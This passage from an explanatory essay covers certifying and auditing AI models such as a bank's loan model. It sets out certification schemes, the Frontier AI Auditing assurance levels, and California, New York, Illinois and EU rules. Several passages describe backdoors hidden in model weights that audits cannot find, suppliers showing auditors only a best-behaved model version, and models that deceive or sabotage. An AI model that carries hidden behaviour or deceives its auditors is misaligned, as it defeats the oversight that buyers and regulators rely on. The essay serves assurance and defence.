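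The loan model could easily reach the lowest levels, because its interface is simple to describe and a laboratory could test and attack it like any other product. Difficulties start at level 4, where evaluators compare the code with a design that gives the purpose of each module. In ordinary software, an evaluator can read the code of a password-checking module to see whether it checks passwords. In the loan model, weights take the place of that code, and nobody assigned a purpose to any group of them, so the evaluator has no such design to compare them with.

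Even if researchers could one day describe what every part of a network does, an evaluator would still need a specification, an independent statement of what the model ought to do. If the weights contained a backdoor, an accurate description would include it, so comparing the two would reveal no discrepancy. Short lists of readable rules can meet this need, as can narrow properties that somebody has stated in advance and proved, but a large network as a whole can't.

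The software around the model, including the program that checks the payslips or blocks unauthorised payments, can still earn a high level. This can mislead buyers, because the certificate covers only the parts the supplier chose to submit. A lending product could truthfully advertise level 4 even if its model was not part of the evaluation. The bank should read the security target, the document that states what the evaluators examined.

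### Certificates for AI

Most certificates that AI suppliers can earn today cover the company or the controls around a model. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. A certification body checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and reviewed its own work. A supplier could pass and still sell a model with a backdoor, because the auditors don't search the model's weights.

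HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, has a programme for systems that use AI. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the AI Underwriting Company launched in 2025, combines a review of controls with tests of how the agent behaves under attack. These two schemes come closer to what the bank wants. But attack tests have the same limits as any other red teaming, and none of the schemes can certify that a model has no hidden behaviour.

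### Who audits AI companies, and who pays

The most thorough account of outside audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It reports that in December 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access, as ordinary customers do. A few, mainly government institutes in Britain and the United States, had tested deeper access. Participation was voluntary, contracts were confidential, and companies often updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back. Developers' reports sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them.

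In better examples of outside checking, METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Evaluators mostly studied what models can do and, increasingly, whether models tend to deceive, but paid much less attention to how the companies make decisions.

An audit can mislead even when its findings about what it examined are correct, and Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A developer has many versions of a model, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved one. The company may later loosen a filter or connect a new tool, so the old findings no longer apply. Or the public service may be well protected while the servers that hold the weights are not. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and internal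 decisions. The loan model's supplier could unintentionally mislead a bank in the same ways if it let an auditor see only the model on sale.

The party that needs an auditor's approval usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want contracts to rule out payment that depends on the result, but they consider this insufficient because an auditor who hopes for future work still has a reason to be lenient. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. An AI auditor might struggle to stay below such a limit because there are so few frontier developers. The paper calls for urgent research on other ways to pay auditors.

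Expertise is also scarce, and many of the people who have it own shares in the companies they would examine. Under the proposed compromise, lead auditors could not directly hold shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose any they hold.

### Four proposed levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

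| Level | Time and cost | What auditors get | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internal information about the models; training records; staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
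| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights and training data; authority to examine anything | Collusion; tampered monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; surprise inspections; several separate audit teams | Unknown methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

As with the Common Criteria, a level describes how strong the check was, not how good the safeguards are. After an AAL-3 audit, the auditors could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

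The boundary between AAL-2 and AAL-3 matters most for trust. Auditors at the first two levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They may catch carelessness, selective reporting and broken promises, which are probably far more common than fraud, but they aren't equipped to catch a supplier that planted a backdoor on purpose. From AAL-3 upwards, audits are designed to expose most concealment, and somebody other than the company must pay the auditors. Even an AAL-3 auditor with access to every model weight could miss a backdoor that no feasible analysis reveals, though years of access to training would make it harder to plant one unnoticed.

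The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, its authors judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They gave early 2027 and late 2027 as possible dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4, if large investments began soon. The date for AAL-4 looks optimistic because that level relies partly on hardware attestation, which researchers have broken, and on cryptography, in which AI models have now found new weaknesses.

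Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, which could gain from a larger market for audits. The proposal is more credible because it lists what each level cannot detect, which people selling audits seldom do.

These prices suit companies with billions in revenue. A bank wouldn't spend $300,000 to audit one loan model that saves it a few clerks' salaries. Twenty banks that buy the same model could split the cost at $15,000 each, if the supplier agreed to a single audit and then ran the same model for all of them.

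### Duties to publish, to report and to be checked

Laws on AI safety may require a company to publish its safety plans, report incidents to officials, or let an outsider check what it does. Publishing lets outsiders compare the company's claims with what happens, and reporting informs officials of failures the company has noticed. Only an outside check tests whether the claims are true before something goes wrong.

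California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on publishing and reporting. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes them and the new Illinois law as very similar apart from audits. Under all three, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on their models, and send risk assessments and incident reports to the state. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have 15 days to report an incident under California's law and 72 hours under New York's.

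Illinois adds a requirement for outside audits through SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer that built an equally capable model with less computing would not be covered.

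The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, requires the developer to hire an auditor each year with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

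This audit mainly checks whether a company complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls. But a developer with a weak framework could follow it and pass. Haddon-Cave's speech quotes a railway inspector who saw the same weakness in safety audits, which checked compliance with the accepted safety case but seldom assessed whether the case was adequate. The law also doesn't expressly give auditors access to the weights, so an auditor would have to argue that the work required it.

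The penalties are modest. According to Latham & Watkins, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered, and about the price of one AAL-2 audit. A developer may worry more about a bad report that customers and insurers can read.

None of these American laws covers the loan model, which takes far less computing to train. The European Union's AI Act covers it if a lender uses it to judge the creditworthiness of people in the EU, because the Act classes that use as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article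 was originally due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 on a new date of 2 December 2027.

| Law | Publish | Report | Be checked by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports | Incidents within 15 days; risk assessments | No |
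| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Incidents within 72 hours; risk assessments | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger; risk assessments | Yearly, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, for credit scoring | An entry in a public database | Serious incidents | No routine audit, but authorities can investigate |

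For credit scoring, the EU lets suppliers assess their own compliance. The supplier compiles the technical documents, declares that the system conforms and puts a CE mark on it. A bank could easily mistake that mark for an independent assessment. If the bank wants an independent auditor to examine the loan model, it has to write the right to an audit into the contract before it buys, and specify whether the auditor may see the weights, the training data and each later version.
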